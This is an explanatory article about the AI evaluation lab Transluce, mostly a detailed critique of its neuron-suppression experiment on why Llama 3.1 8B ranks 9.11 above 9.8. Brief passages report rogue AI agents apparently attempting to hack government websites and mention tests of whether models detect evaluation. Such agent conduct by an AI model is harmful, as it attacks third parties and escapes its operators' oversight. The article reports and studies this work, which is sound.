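# Transluce's investigations of particular language models and how they were received

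## Transluce and the kinds of evidence it publishes

Transluce is an American nonprofit research lab that studies other organisations' AI models and publishes the results. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded it and announced it on 23 October 2024. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and gives its registered name as Clarity AI Research Inc. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes the lab as a third-party evaluator and limits the terms on which it takes money from AI developers and their staff.

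Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He used to be a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile on a Singapore government website. Transluce has since investigated several of OpenAI's models. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a fundraising appeal written by the lab, credits him with designing MMLU, a common test of language models' abilities. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, received her doctorate from MIT in 2021. MIT News highlighted a Wired article in which Steven Levy described her work on the unknown behaviours of AI agents and presented Transluce as a way to study them further.

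In an open letter signed "Jacob and Sarah", Transluce's founders said they wanted to build tools for understanding AI systems and use them to bring about an industry standard. They wrote that even experts cannot reliably predict how a model will behave once the public has it. They argued that manual study could not keep up because the activity inside a model amounts to megabytes of unlabelled numbers, the possible prompts are endless, and the training text is on the scale of the internet. They therefore proposed that AI systems should do much of this work and explain the results to people.

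They also wanted the tools to be open, arguing that companies "building AI systems cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". A company that profits from releasing a model has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the model is safe to release. Transluce therefore planned to publish its tools and apply them first to models that anyone could inspect, so that outsiders could find its mistakes. It would then work with AI companies and governments to bring their internal assessments up to the public standard.

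When the letter appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader raised a drawback of openness. Developers can tune their models to a public test until the score no longer measures much (Goodhart's law), whereas an evaluator that keeps the test private and runs it as a service at least knows how many attempts a company has made. This is a good objection to publishing a fixed test with a passing score. It applies less to an investigation of what one model did, because there is no score to optimize and other people can check the claim only if the material is public.

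### Models, neurons and transcripts

A language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the user's words into chunks called tokens, turns the tokens into numbers and passes the numbers through a stack of layers. The last layer produces one more token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes.

Many of those layers contain neurons. A neuron in this sense is a small calculation: it multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function. In symbols,

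$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n),$$

where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $a$ is the neuron's activation. (Current models use somewhat more elaborate formulas, but the idea carries over.) Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activation changes with every token, so a neuron may have a value near zero through most of a text and a large one at a particular word.

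Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field that tries to reverse-engineer models, recounts how researchers looked for neurons that each stood for one concept and found that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons instead. Labels for the combinations then turned out to be less precise than they had seemed. A pattern that researchers had labelled "God" could also become active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no evident connection to the label. Any explanation based on a model's activations can be wrong in this way, even though the activations are exact, because a person or, in Transluce's case, another AI system has to put them into words.

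Reasoning models are trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which describes an early reasoning model, says that training teaches the models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Developers often hide the chain of thought from users, so an outside tester may see only the final answer.

A tool is a program that a model can call while it works, for instance to search the web or run code. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. In conversation, it is easy to miss whether a model has a tool. A model with a code tool can send a script to a computer and get the real output back. Without the tool, the model can still write a script followed by plausible output, but it generates that output as text without running the script.

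A transcript is a record of the user's messages, the model's replies, any calls to tools and what the tools returned. Researchers also call it a trace, particularly when an agent produced it. A single transcript can be very long and a study may collect thousands, so Transluce built Docent, a tool for searching and comparing them.

### Studying a model from inside and from outside

Meta publishes the roughly eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, record its activations, set chosen neurons to zero and run the same prompt again. If the answer changes, those neurons affected it. The main appeal of open weights is that researchers can intervene on a suspected cause instead of guessing from the text alone.

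OpenAI does not publish the weights of o3, and Anthropic does not publish those of its Claude models, but outsiders can send text to these models and study the responses. Another reader of the founding letter asked how Transluce's tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o when the weights of neither were public. The founders had said that the suite scaled from Llama 3.1 8B to those two models. The suite included tools that read neurons, which require the weights, and tools that draw out behaviour through conversation, which require only an account.

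Working from outputs takes longer than it might seem, as *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, a paper from outside Transluce, illustrates. Its researchers would ideally have looked for an internal feature corresponding to a model's belief that a situation was real. They didn't have the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones at the time), so they asked the model a question at the end of each scenario instead. The answers varied with the wording, so they tried 162 different questions.

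Conversation is also limited as evidence when the investigator is looking for a particular behavior. If a researcher, or an AI system built for the purpose, keeps rephrasing a request until a model misbehaves, the transcript proves that the model can misbehave in that way. The elicited rate, which is how often the model does so when somebody is trying to make it happen, may be far above the rate in ordinary use. Transcripts from ordinary use would show the ordinary rate, but the developer holds most of them.

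An outsider who studies outputs can test the strongest models and see the same behaviour that users will see. Sometimes a developer also grants pre-release access, which lets outsiders test a model before the public can use it. Warnings are most useful at that stage, but the developer decides who gets access and for how long, and may still change the model before release.

Transluce also publishes evidence that requires neither model weights nor an account. When an AI agent uses the web, the services it visits may keep public records of its requests. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the public logs of a web security service in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* and offered their data for download. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese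 web archive with a feature that agents could use to send requests and retrieve pages. Unlike laboratory tests, such records document events on the real internet. They do not identify the model or whoever was running it, so investigators have to infer both from other evidence.

With so many routes to a model, its developer's own tests cannot be the only source of knowledge about it. The developer does start with large advantages. It has the weights, the training data, the hidden chains of thought and the logs of real use, and it can often hire the best people. Grant Sanderson makes the last point in 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a recruitment page for the lab on the site of his mathematics channel: the skills needed to search for very rare behaviours are the ones that AI companies want for building models, and most people who have them go there. (He was recommending Transluce to job-seekers,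 so this is praise from a partner.)

But a developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and nobody can try every prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reported that OpenAI expressed a similar view of what the public needs in September 2026, writing that decisions about the pace of AI development should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

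The line between inside and outside has since become less sharp. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, described a six-week arrangement under which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviours such as deception. The review concerns how well those tests measure what they are supposed to measure, which staff could not determine just by using the model.

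### The investigations

By November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed 29 items. Many are about methods for training AI systems to examine other AI systems, and a few are news. The table below lists those about the behavior of particular models or agents, plus one comparison from the lab's product blog, *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026). Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. The two Codex models are OpenAI models for programming.

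Three projects from the summer of 2026 have a wider scope. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues unexpected behaviours that automated methods elicited from models. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act differently when they can tell who the user is. The third project is an evaluation focused on mental health.

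| Date | Model | Access | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Open weights | Intervention on neurons while the model runs |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, before its release | Permission from OpenAI | Elicited conversations |
| 5 June 2025 | Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Open weights | Harmful behaviours elicited by AI systems that write prompts |
| 11 February 2026 | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex | Outputs | Comparison of transcripts from Transluce's own benchmark runs |
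| 21 July 2026 (WeirdChat) | Many models | Outputs | Automated elicitation in simulated conversations |
| 6 August 2026 (user awareness) | Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 | Outputs | Comparison of behaviour towards different users |
| 31 August 2026 (mental health) | Many models | Outputs | Automated evaluation |
| 23 September 2026 | Agents, some of which Transluce links to OpenAI | Public records | Logs of urlquery.net |
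| 30 September 2026 | Agents on government websites | Public records | Logs of urlquery.net and records of Arquivo.pt |
| 4 and 14 October 2026 | Agents, mostly unidentified | Public records | Traces of agent activity on public web services |

The kind of access Transluce has to a model does not always determine the kind of evidence it publishes. The models in the June 2025 study all had open weights, but the behaviours it examined were the models' written replies to prompts. The founders had planned to begin with open models and turn to the companies later, but less than six months separated the Llama experiment from the report on o3.

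Transluce labels some write-ups "technical demonstrations" and says it vets them less thoroughly than its research reports. A demonstration is meant to show that a tool works, and one striking example can do that. Showing why a model gave a certain answer takes further experiments, to rule out other explanations that might fit the same example. The label is therefore worth checking before relying on a write-up's explanation of a model's behavior.

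Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page labels the October 2026 items as volunteer blog posts, and in two of the three, neither the model nor its operator is known. The Terminal-Bench comparison doubles as a tutorial for Docent, so Transluce had a product to promote. But Transluce also provided the transcripts and step-by-step instructions, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

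## An experiment inside Llama 3.1: why it said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Transluce's earliest investigation of a particular model concerned an arithmetic mistake. When people asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the conversational version of Meta's small model, whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, it often answered 9.11. Other language models made the same mistake. In December 2024, Steinhardt gave a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, and listed the mistake among the puzzling behaviours that the lab had used its new tool, Monitor, to understand. Monitor shows the neurons that are active while Llama answers a question, gives each a short English description, and lets the user turn groups of them up or down. Monitor and the neuron descriptions were two of the three demonstrations that accompanied Transluce's launch.

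In Bible verses, dates and software versions, 9.11 comes after 9.8. Version 9.11 of a program, for example, is newer than version 9.8. Llama's software also splits 9.11 into a 9, a point and an 11, so the model receives the 11 as one unit. The model may therefore confuse these uses with decimal numbers. Transluce looked for neurons that showed signs of this confusion, then switched those neurons off to see whether the answers improved.

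### A description for every neuron

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. An investigator can't use a neuron's activation without some idea of what the neuron responds to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had AI systems write the descriptions. One team member took about 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron by hand, so one person would need about 27,500 hours to describe them all, or about 14 years of full-time work.

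The team ran the model on a million real conversations with chatbots and ten billion tokens of web text. For each neuron they kept the short excerpts that produced its most extreme activations, both positive and negative. Llama's neurons can go negative because each one multiplies two sums together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(u \cdot z)\,(v \cdot z).$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers from earlier in the model, $u$ and $v$ are two lists of fixed weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. A neuron's highest and lowest values can occur on different kinds of text. One neuron had its lowest values on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest, and its highest on phrases such as "east coast". Choi and colleagues therefore described the two extremes separately, which doubled the work.

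GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, read 10 to 20 of a neuron's excerpts with the most activating words highlighted and wrote a guess at what they had in common. A single guess was often useless. For one neuron in the last layer, one guess was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which was close to the truth. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own best guesses for 2,000 neurons, then had it make 25 guesses for each end of every neuron and kept the best.

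The team had to choose the best of 25 guesses almost a million times, so it trained a copy of Llama as a "simulator" to help score them automatically. Given a description and an excerpt, the simulator predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. A description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations over 20 excerpts on which the neuron was very active and 5 random excerpts. The random excerpts penalised vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity everywhere. The guess about technical information scored 0.01 and the one about word fragments scored 0.86. Writing and scoring all the descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents a neuron.

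Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The expert was one of the authors, chosen for writing descriptions that consistently scored higher than three other people's. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, so it might have been biased towards their style. When the team repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

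The descriptions are roughly as good as a careful person's, but they still leave much of a neuron's activity unexplained. A correlation of 0.61 means that a description accounts for a little over a third of the variation in its neuron's activity (0.61² is 0.37), and the neuron was very active on most of the excerpts in the test. The authors warned that neurons with a high attribution (a large estimated effect on the answer) often have activations below that top range, where the description may not apply. They also saw "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The same label appears in the explanation of the arithmetic mistake.

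Because a concept usually corresponds to a combination of neurons, many researchers would not have started with single neurons, but would have trained a second network to re-express the model's activity in cleaner units. Later work gives some support to Transluce's choice. In a follow-up from the lab, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama matched a verb to its subject, and that neurons did as well on this task as the cleaner units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the units learned by one kind of second network are close copies of single neurons. But in 29 per cent of the pairs it examined in Google's Gemma 3 4B, the neuron's activity was a poor guide to when the learned unit was active. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to look,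 but a neuron's label needs to be checked in each new context.

### Activation and attribution

Monitor can rank neurons in two ways. In activation mode, it looks for unusually strong activity. For *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Dasdan, Shah and colleagues used Monitor to study how the model handles moral dilemmas, and they worked out from Monitor's published code how the default view selects neurons. This view keeps a neuron if its activation at some token is among the most extreme 1 in 100,000 at either end of that neuron's range, then discards neurons whose descriptions the software has not flagged as interesting.

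This ranking finds neurons that are doing something out of the ordinary, whether or not they influence the answer. A neuron might respond strongly to the digits 9.11 while the later layers ignore it. Attribution mode is meant to catch the neurons that matter for one chosen word of the output. Both answers to the question begin with a 9 and a point, so the natural word to choose is the next one, the 11 or the 8. Monitor computes

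$$\text{attribution} = a \times \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen word. The second factor is a gradient: it measures how fast the logarithm of the probability would change if somebody nudged the activation slightly. Multiplying it by the whole activation gives an estimate of how far the log-probability would fall if the neuron dropped to zero.

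Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 for the word 11. Its attribution is their product, 0.6, so without this neuron the log-probability of 11 should be about 0.6 lower. That would multiply the probability by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. If a neuron's attribution is negative, the model would be more likely to write 11 without it.

Attribution is popular because it is cheap. To measure every neuron's effect exactly, a researcher would have to run the model once for each neuron, more than 450,000 times for a single question. A single backward pass, the calculation that training also uses to adjust the weights, gives all the gradients at once. The price is that each estimate assumes a straight line. If $F(a)$ is the log-probability as a function of the activation, the true effect of removing the neuron is

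$$F(a) - F(0) = aF'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2F''(a) + \dots$$

and attribution keeps only the first term on the right. When the curve bends between $a$ and zero, the estimate can be badly off.

Several studies have measured the error in a closely related method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation for the one from a different prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real interventions on the connections inside a model and found only a weak relation ($R^2$ = 0.27). On average, the estimates were also about twice as large as they should have been. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error comes from the squared term, which can be computed with modest extra work. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes combining the estimates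 with a small number of exact measurements.

Attribution can also miss important components. *AtP* (2024) describes how this happens in attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. When the attention on a word is already close to its maximum, a small change in the input to attention hardly affects it, so the gradient is near zero even though a large change would have a large effect. The neurons with high attribution are therefore only candidates, and the list may be incomplete. This matters less in the 9.11 experiment because Transluce went on to switch the candidates off and count the answers.

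### The linter and its three clusters

Even a filtered list of neurons is too long to read. For the moral dilemmas, Dasdan and colleagues exported between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons per prompt. Monitor therefore has an "AI linter", named after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. It groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters and highlights the ones that seem out of place for the question.

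The grouping uses only the neurons' descriptions. GPT-4o-mini first shortens each description. Another model turns the shortened text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups similar lists into clusters. GPT-4o-mini then writes a title summarizing the descriptions in each cluster and rates how alike the cluster's members are. Dasdan and colleagues point out that no step checks a title against what the neurons in the cluster do.

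For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the linter found clusters about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. These topics are irrelevant to comparing two decimals, but each is connected with the digits. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and "9:8" and "9:11" look like references to a chapter and verse.

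Only two of these would help explain the mistake. Dates and Bible verses both put 9.11 after 9.8, so a model that drew on either might pick the wrong number. The gravity cluster shows that Llama associates 9.8 with physics, but that doesn't obviously explain why it would rank 9.11 as larger.

Readers can easily read too much into such clusters. In the study of moral dilemmas, Monitor produced between 286 and 755 clusters per prompt, averaging 575. Those conversations were much longer than a question about two numbers, so Transluce presumably had fewer clusters to look through. Still, anyone who searches a long list of topics for something that fits the digits 9 and 11 will probably find it. Dasdan and colleagues drew no conclusion from the labels about what caused the model's moral judgments.

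### Switching the neurons off

Monitor can also turn off neurons related to a concept. The user types a phrase such as "Bible verses", and the software finds the 500 neurons whose descriptions match it best, or about one in 900 of the model's neurons. It can then hold all 500 at zero, so that later layers receive nothing from them while the rest of the model runs as usual. Many of the 500 were probably close to zero anyway, so any effect must come from the ones that were active on the question.

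A better answer to one question would be weak evidence, because small disturbances can change a model's answer when neither answer is strongly favored. Transluce therefore built a larger test from 20 whole numbers, each combined with 4 one-digit and 4 two-digit decimal endings. Pairing every one-digit ending with every two-digit ending for each whole number gave 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. Transluce put each pair into 2 question templates and in 2 orders, with the larger number first or second, for a total of 1,280 questions.

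The last column converts the percentages Transluce reported into numbers of questions. Because those percentages are whole numbers, each count may be off by about six.

| Neurons held at zero | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 691–730 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 |
| Combined set of concepts, according to the text | 77% | 986 |
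| Combined set of concepts, according to the figure | 79% | 1,011 |

Without any intervention, Llama answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing. With the Bible-verse neurons turned off, it got about 269 more questions right and still missed about 307. The improvement is much too large to be due to chance. Turning off random neurons changed the score by at most two percentage points in either direction, so turning off neurons does not in itself help.

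Transluce gave two figures for the combined set, and they differ by about 26 questions. Nothing important depends on which is correct. Either way, the other concepts added between one and three points to what the Bible verses had achieved alone, no more than the spread among the random controls. Most of the effect belongs to the neurons that matched "Bible verses", and the September 11 explanation, which sounds just as plausible, gets little separate support from these totals. (The two sets may overlap, however: a neuron that responds to numbers with punctuation between them could match both descriptions.)

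Transluce changed a small group of neurons in the model, kept the question the same and got a different answer in hundreds of cases. That is good evidence that those neurons contribute to the mistake. It is harder to establish whether they do so by representing Bible verses.

### What the test leaves open

Transluce itself listed several reservations, including that it had found the suspicious concepts using the same questions on which it then measured the improvement. When researchers search many concepts for ones that seem to matter on a set of questions, some will fit the peculiarities of that set, and the improvement will look larger than it would on new questions. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the concepts on one half of the data and measuring the effect on the other half. With a gain of 21 points, it would be surprising if the whole effect disappeared, but it could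 well shrink.

Some suspicious-looking concepts also turned out not to matter. The linter flagged climbing, for instance, but switching off the climbing neurons did not improve accuracy. This is a reason not to rely on the linter alone, because an odd cluster may cause the mistake or may just happen to be active at the same time.

The climbing result also bears on another of Transluce's caveats, that suppressing any excess activity might help. Hundreds of active but irrelevant neurons could interfere with the comparison of two numbers, whatever the neurons' subject. The random controls do not rule this out, because randomly chosen neurons are mostly inactive on any given question, so removing them removes little noise. A better control would use neurons that are as active on these questions as the Bible-verse neurons but have descriptions unrelated to verses, dates or numbers. The climbing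 neurons come close to this, and the failure of their removal to help is some evidence against the noise explanation. But they represent only one concept and may have been less active than the Bible-verse neurons.

Setting neurons to zero is also a fairly crude intervention, because a neuron may seldom be zero in that position. The later layers would then receive a combination of values unlike any in training. Arora and colleagues mention this risk in their later work on Llama. In their main tests they instead set neurons to their average value over a set of texts, which disturbs the model less. Repeating the 9.11 test that way would show whether the gain depends on using zero.

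Their work also gives an example of stronger evidence for a label. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense for the task. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changed each group's activity. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a capital, but of a different state, so the part of the answer that changed was the part one would predict from the label. (One group, labelled "state", had no effect on the top answer, much like climbing.) In the 9.11 experiment, one could predict from the label "Bible verses" only that accuracy would go up, which could have happened for other reasons.

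Transluce doesn't list this among its caveats, but in every pair it built, the larger number is the one with a single digit after the decimal point. Transluce balanced the order of the numbers, so a model that always chose the first number would get exactly 640 of the 1,280 questions right. But it didn't balance the number of decimal digits, so a model that always chose the number with fewer digits would get all 1,280 right without comparing their values.

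To see how this could produce the result, let

$$m = \log p(\text{one-digit ending}) - \log p(\text{two-digit ending})$$

for a given question. Llama is right whenever $m$ is above zero, because the one-digit ending is always correct. Now suppose that switching off the Bible-verse neurons adds the same amount $b$ to $m$ on every question and does nothing else. All the questions on which $m$ was between $-b$ and zero would flip from wrong to right. If 21 per cent of the questions were in that band, accuracy would rise from 55 to 76 per cent, exactly as observed. The model would have become no better at decimals. It would just have acquired a stronger taste for short endings, or lost a taste for long ones.

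This alternative is plausible, since Choi and colleagues had seen "bible" neurons active on unrelated text. The neurons could, for example, respond to two-digit numbers after punctuation and make the model more likely to write them. Their descriptions would still mention Bible verses, because verse references in that form are common on the web and would appear in many of the excerpts that activate the neurons most.

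The obvious test is to add pairs in which the longer number is larger, such as 9.2 and 9.35. If the intervention only made the model prefer short endings, the model would get these pairs wrong, and in an even mix of the two kinds of pair, accuracy would rise on one half and fall on the other. If the intervention repaired the comparison, accuracy on the new pairs should stay roughly the same, because 9.35 is the larger decimal whether or not the model also reads the numbers as Bible verses.

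But accuracy alone might not reveal a moderate shift towards 9.2, because Llama may be so confident about 9.35 that few answers flip. Measuring $m$ instead doesn't completely solve the problem. Verse 35 also comes after verse 2, so if Llama really was reading the numbers as verses, that reading supported the correct answer, and removing it would also move $m$ towards 9.2.

Pairs like 9.8 and 9.05 avoid this problem. The shorter number is larger as a decimal, and 8 is also later than 5 as a verse, so the Bible reading does not favour the wrong answer. Removing that reading should therefore not raise $m$, whereas a general shift towards one-digit endings would, as it does for 9.8 and 9.11. Testing these pairs together with the reversed ones would separate the two explanations fairly well, and nobody needs permission to run the experiment because the weights and descriptions are public.

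Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same model's mistake depended heavily on the format of the prompt. That study had the same imbalance, because in all five of its pairs the number with one digit after the decimal point was the larger.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that a set of 500 neurons, selected because their descriptions mention Bible verses, pushes Llama towards the wrong answer on questions of this kind. This is a narrower claim than "Llama thinks 9.11 is a Bible verse".

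### The name that Llama would not explain

Transluce also used Monitor to examine Llama's response when asked who Nicholas Carlini is. Carlini is a computer scientist known for his work on the security of machine-learning systems. Llama refused to answer, but Monitor showed that neurons with descriptions related to cybersecurity were active during the refusal.

The active neurons suggest that the model had at least connected Carlini's name with the right field, despite its refusal. Developers train models to decline some questions about individuals, partly to protect privacy and partly because models invent biographies, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model had never come across him. In their letter, the founders had imagined using internal activity in a similar way, to search for cases where features related to deception were active but did not show in the output.

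The Carlini case is much weaker evidence than the arithmetic test, since it is a single example and relies on the neurons' labels. Cybersecurity neurons could become active because his name often appears near such words in the training text, even if the model couldn't produce one correct sentence about him. Their activity also doesn't explain the refusal. To find out how much the neurons reveal, one could ask the same question about many researchers in different fields, and about invented people, and see how often the active neurons matched the right profession. One could also turn up the cybersecurity neurons and check whether Llama then gave accurate facts about Carlini that the question hadn't supplied.

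## Whether the Bible-verse explanation holds, and how others took it

9.11 comes after 9.8 in Bible verses, dates and software versions. A neuron that responds to all three may still have a description that mentions only verses, if verses activate it most strongly. So even if an ordering of this kind caused Llama's mistake, Transluce's experiment doesn't establish which one.

The September 11 attacks are the easiest to rule out as the main cause, because they should matter only when one of the numbers is 9.11. Transluce's test contained 80 different two-digit decimals, each in 16 of the 1,280 questions. Even if 9.11 was among them and Llama got all 16 of its questions wrong, 560 of Llama's 576 wrong answers would remain unexplained.

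Dates in general, Bible verses and software versions could each explain more of the errors, and larger numbers could help distinguish between them. Neither 40.8 nor 40.11 can be a date, but the Book of Isaiah has verses 40:8 and 40:11. No book of the Bible has a chapter 200, so 200.8 and 200.11 can only be versions or something similar. If Llama's accuracy improved sharply above 31, that would suggest that dates cause the errors, and an improvement above 150, the number of the last Psalm, would suggest that verses do. Another test would be to keep the numbers the same and add a unit, since 9.8 metres and 9.11 metres are hard to read as dates, verses or versions.

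### The digits after the point

A simpler explanation, without verses or dates, is that Llama may be treating the 8 and the 11 after the decimal points as whole numbers and choosing the larger. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise attributes the similar mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 to the model comparing the last tokens, 11 and 9.

Another model made the mistake in exactly these words. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about Llama's size, compared 9.11 and 9.8 step by step. It wrote that both begin with 9 and that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This is a single answer from a different model, and a model's written reasoning need not match its internal calculation, but it shows that the whole-number rule can produce the mistake without any influence from Bible verses.

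In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva studied the previous version of the model, Llama 3 8B. They had it compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that represented numbers by their size should make far fewer errors when the hundreds digit differs than when the units digit does, but Llama made errors about equally often in both cases. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, which suggests that it usually got one digit wrong and the others right. Levy and Geva therefore suggested that the model stores numbers as digits rather than as quantities.

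Sandoval cites their work as a possible mechanism for the 9.11 mistake, but handling numbers as digits does not by itself explain it. Comparing 9.8 and 9.11 one digit at a time from the decimal point gives the right answer, since 8 is more than 1. The model gets it wrong only if it lines the digits up from the right, as people do with whole numbers, and so compares 08 with 11. Llama's software makes this easier by supplying 11 as one unit.

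The whole-number rule can explain why switching off the Bible-verse neurons helped, but only if those neurons respond to numbers after punctuation in general. In that case, their label is too specific.

### The format of the question

The same digits don't always produce the mistake. Sandoval asked Llama which was bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, in three formats. With only the word "Answer:" after the question, Llama chose 9.8 every time. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, Llama chose 9.11 every time. In the chat format, which adds hidden markers to show whose turn it is, the error rate was 95 per cent according to one passage of the paper and 100 per cent according to another. (An appendix also gives the "Q:" and "A:" wording as the prompt that works, so anyone repeating the experiment should check this first.)

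Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but with a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable next token. This makes the runs nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide little more evidence than one.

The more interesting part of the study is a transplant. Sandoval recorded what the attention part of layer 10 produced in the plain format, where Llama was right, and inserted it into the "Q:" and "A:" format, where Llama was wrong. Llama then chose 9.8. The reverse transplant made it choose 9.11 in the plain format. Sandoval also tried the repair on other pairs:

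| Pair | Plain format | "Q:" and "A:" format | "Q:" and "A:" format after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

The paper reports success on 80 per cent of the pairs, but only two pairs needed repair, and the transplant worked on one of them. This result is good evidence that layer 10's attention matters for the question about 9.8 and 9.11, but hardly any evidence about decimals in general.

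Sandoval's main claim is harder to believe. Attention in each layer of Llama consists of 32 parallel units called heads. According to the paper, transplanting any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads repaired the mistake, transplanting 7 never did, and transplanting odd-numbered heads didn't help. But the model's design doesn't treat even-numbered heads differently from odd-numbered ones. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That would require about 6.5 million runs, one prompt at a time, yet the reported computing time for the project is four to five hours. This part of the work deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

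The table still helps in judging the other explanations. Llama correctly compared 8.12 with 8.7 and 3.25 with 3.4, even though reading them as verses, dates or versions, or applying the whole-number rule, would make 8.12 and 3.25 larger. Whichever of these readings affects the answer, it is only one influence, and Llama often answers correctly despite it, though five pairs are too few to show when.

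The question format also matters for interpreting Transluce's figures, because they cover two templates. An overall accuracy of 55 per cent could mean that Llama was near chance on both, or that it answered most questions correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other. In the second case, the Bible-verse neurons might matter for only one wording. Separate accuracy figures for each template would distinguish the two cases.

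But a format effect is compatible with the neuron account. Attention in layer 10 feeds the neurons in that layer and influences those in every later layer, so the format could change the answer by making the Bible-verse neurons more or less active. Someone could test this by repeating Sandoval's transplant while recording those neurons. If their activity fell as the answer became correct, the two studies would have found different stages of the same process. If it stayed the same, Llama would have at least two separate ways of getting the question right.

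### Distraction and neurons with several jobs

Llama's activations may contain the information needed for the right answer, but irrelevant activity may interfere before the output. Transluce's test of the climbing neurons is weak evidence against this explanation.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) provides some support for the idea that models lose information on the way to an answer. It tested several models on pairs of numbers written in different notations and trained simple classifiers to identify the larger number from the models' activations. The classifiers were much more accurate than the models' own answers. Unlike the classifiers, the models also got worse as the numbers gained digits. But a classifier might be doing part of the comparison itself, using digits stored in the activations, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already worked out the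 answer.

The same study found that models struggle to compare two numbers within about 7 per cent of each other. Since 9.8 is 7.6 per cent larger than 9.11, closeness might contribute to the mistake. But it can't fully explain it, because Llama correctly compared 7.85 and 7.9, which differ by less than 1 per cent.

Choi and colleagues saw "bible" neurons active on unrelated text, which suggests that the Bible-verse neurons may have several functions. If so, switching them off should also change Llama's answers to questions that don't resemble verses, and a general test of its abilities would reveal this.

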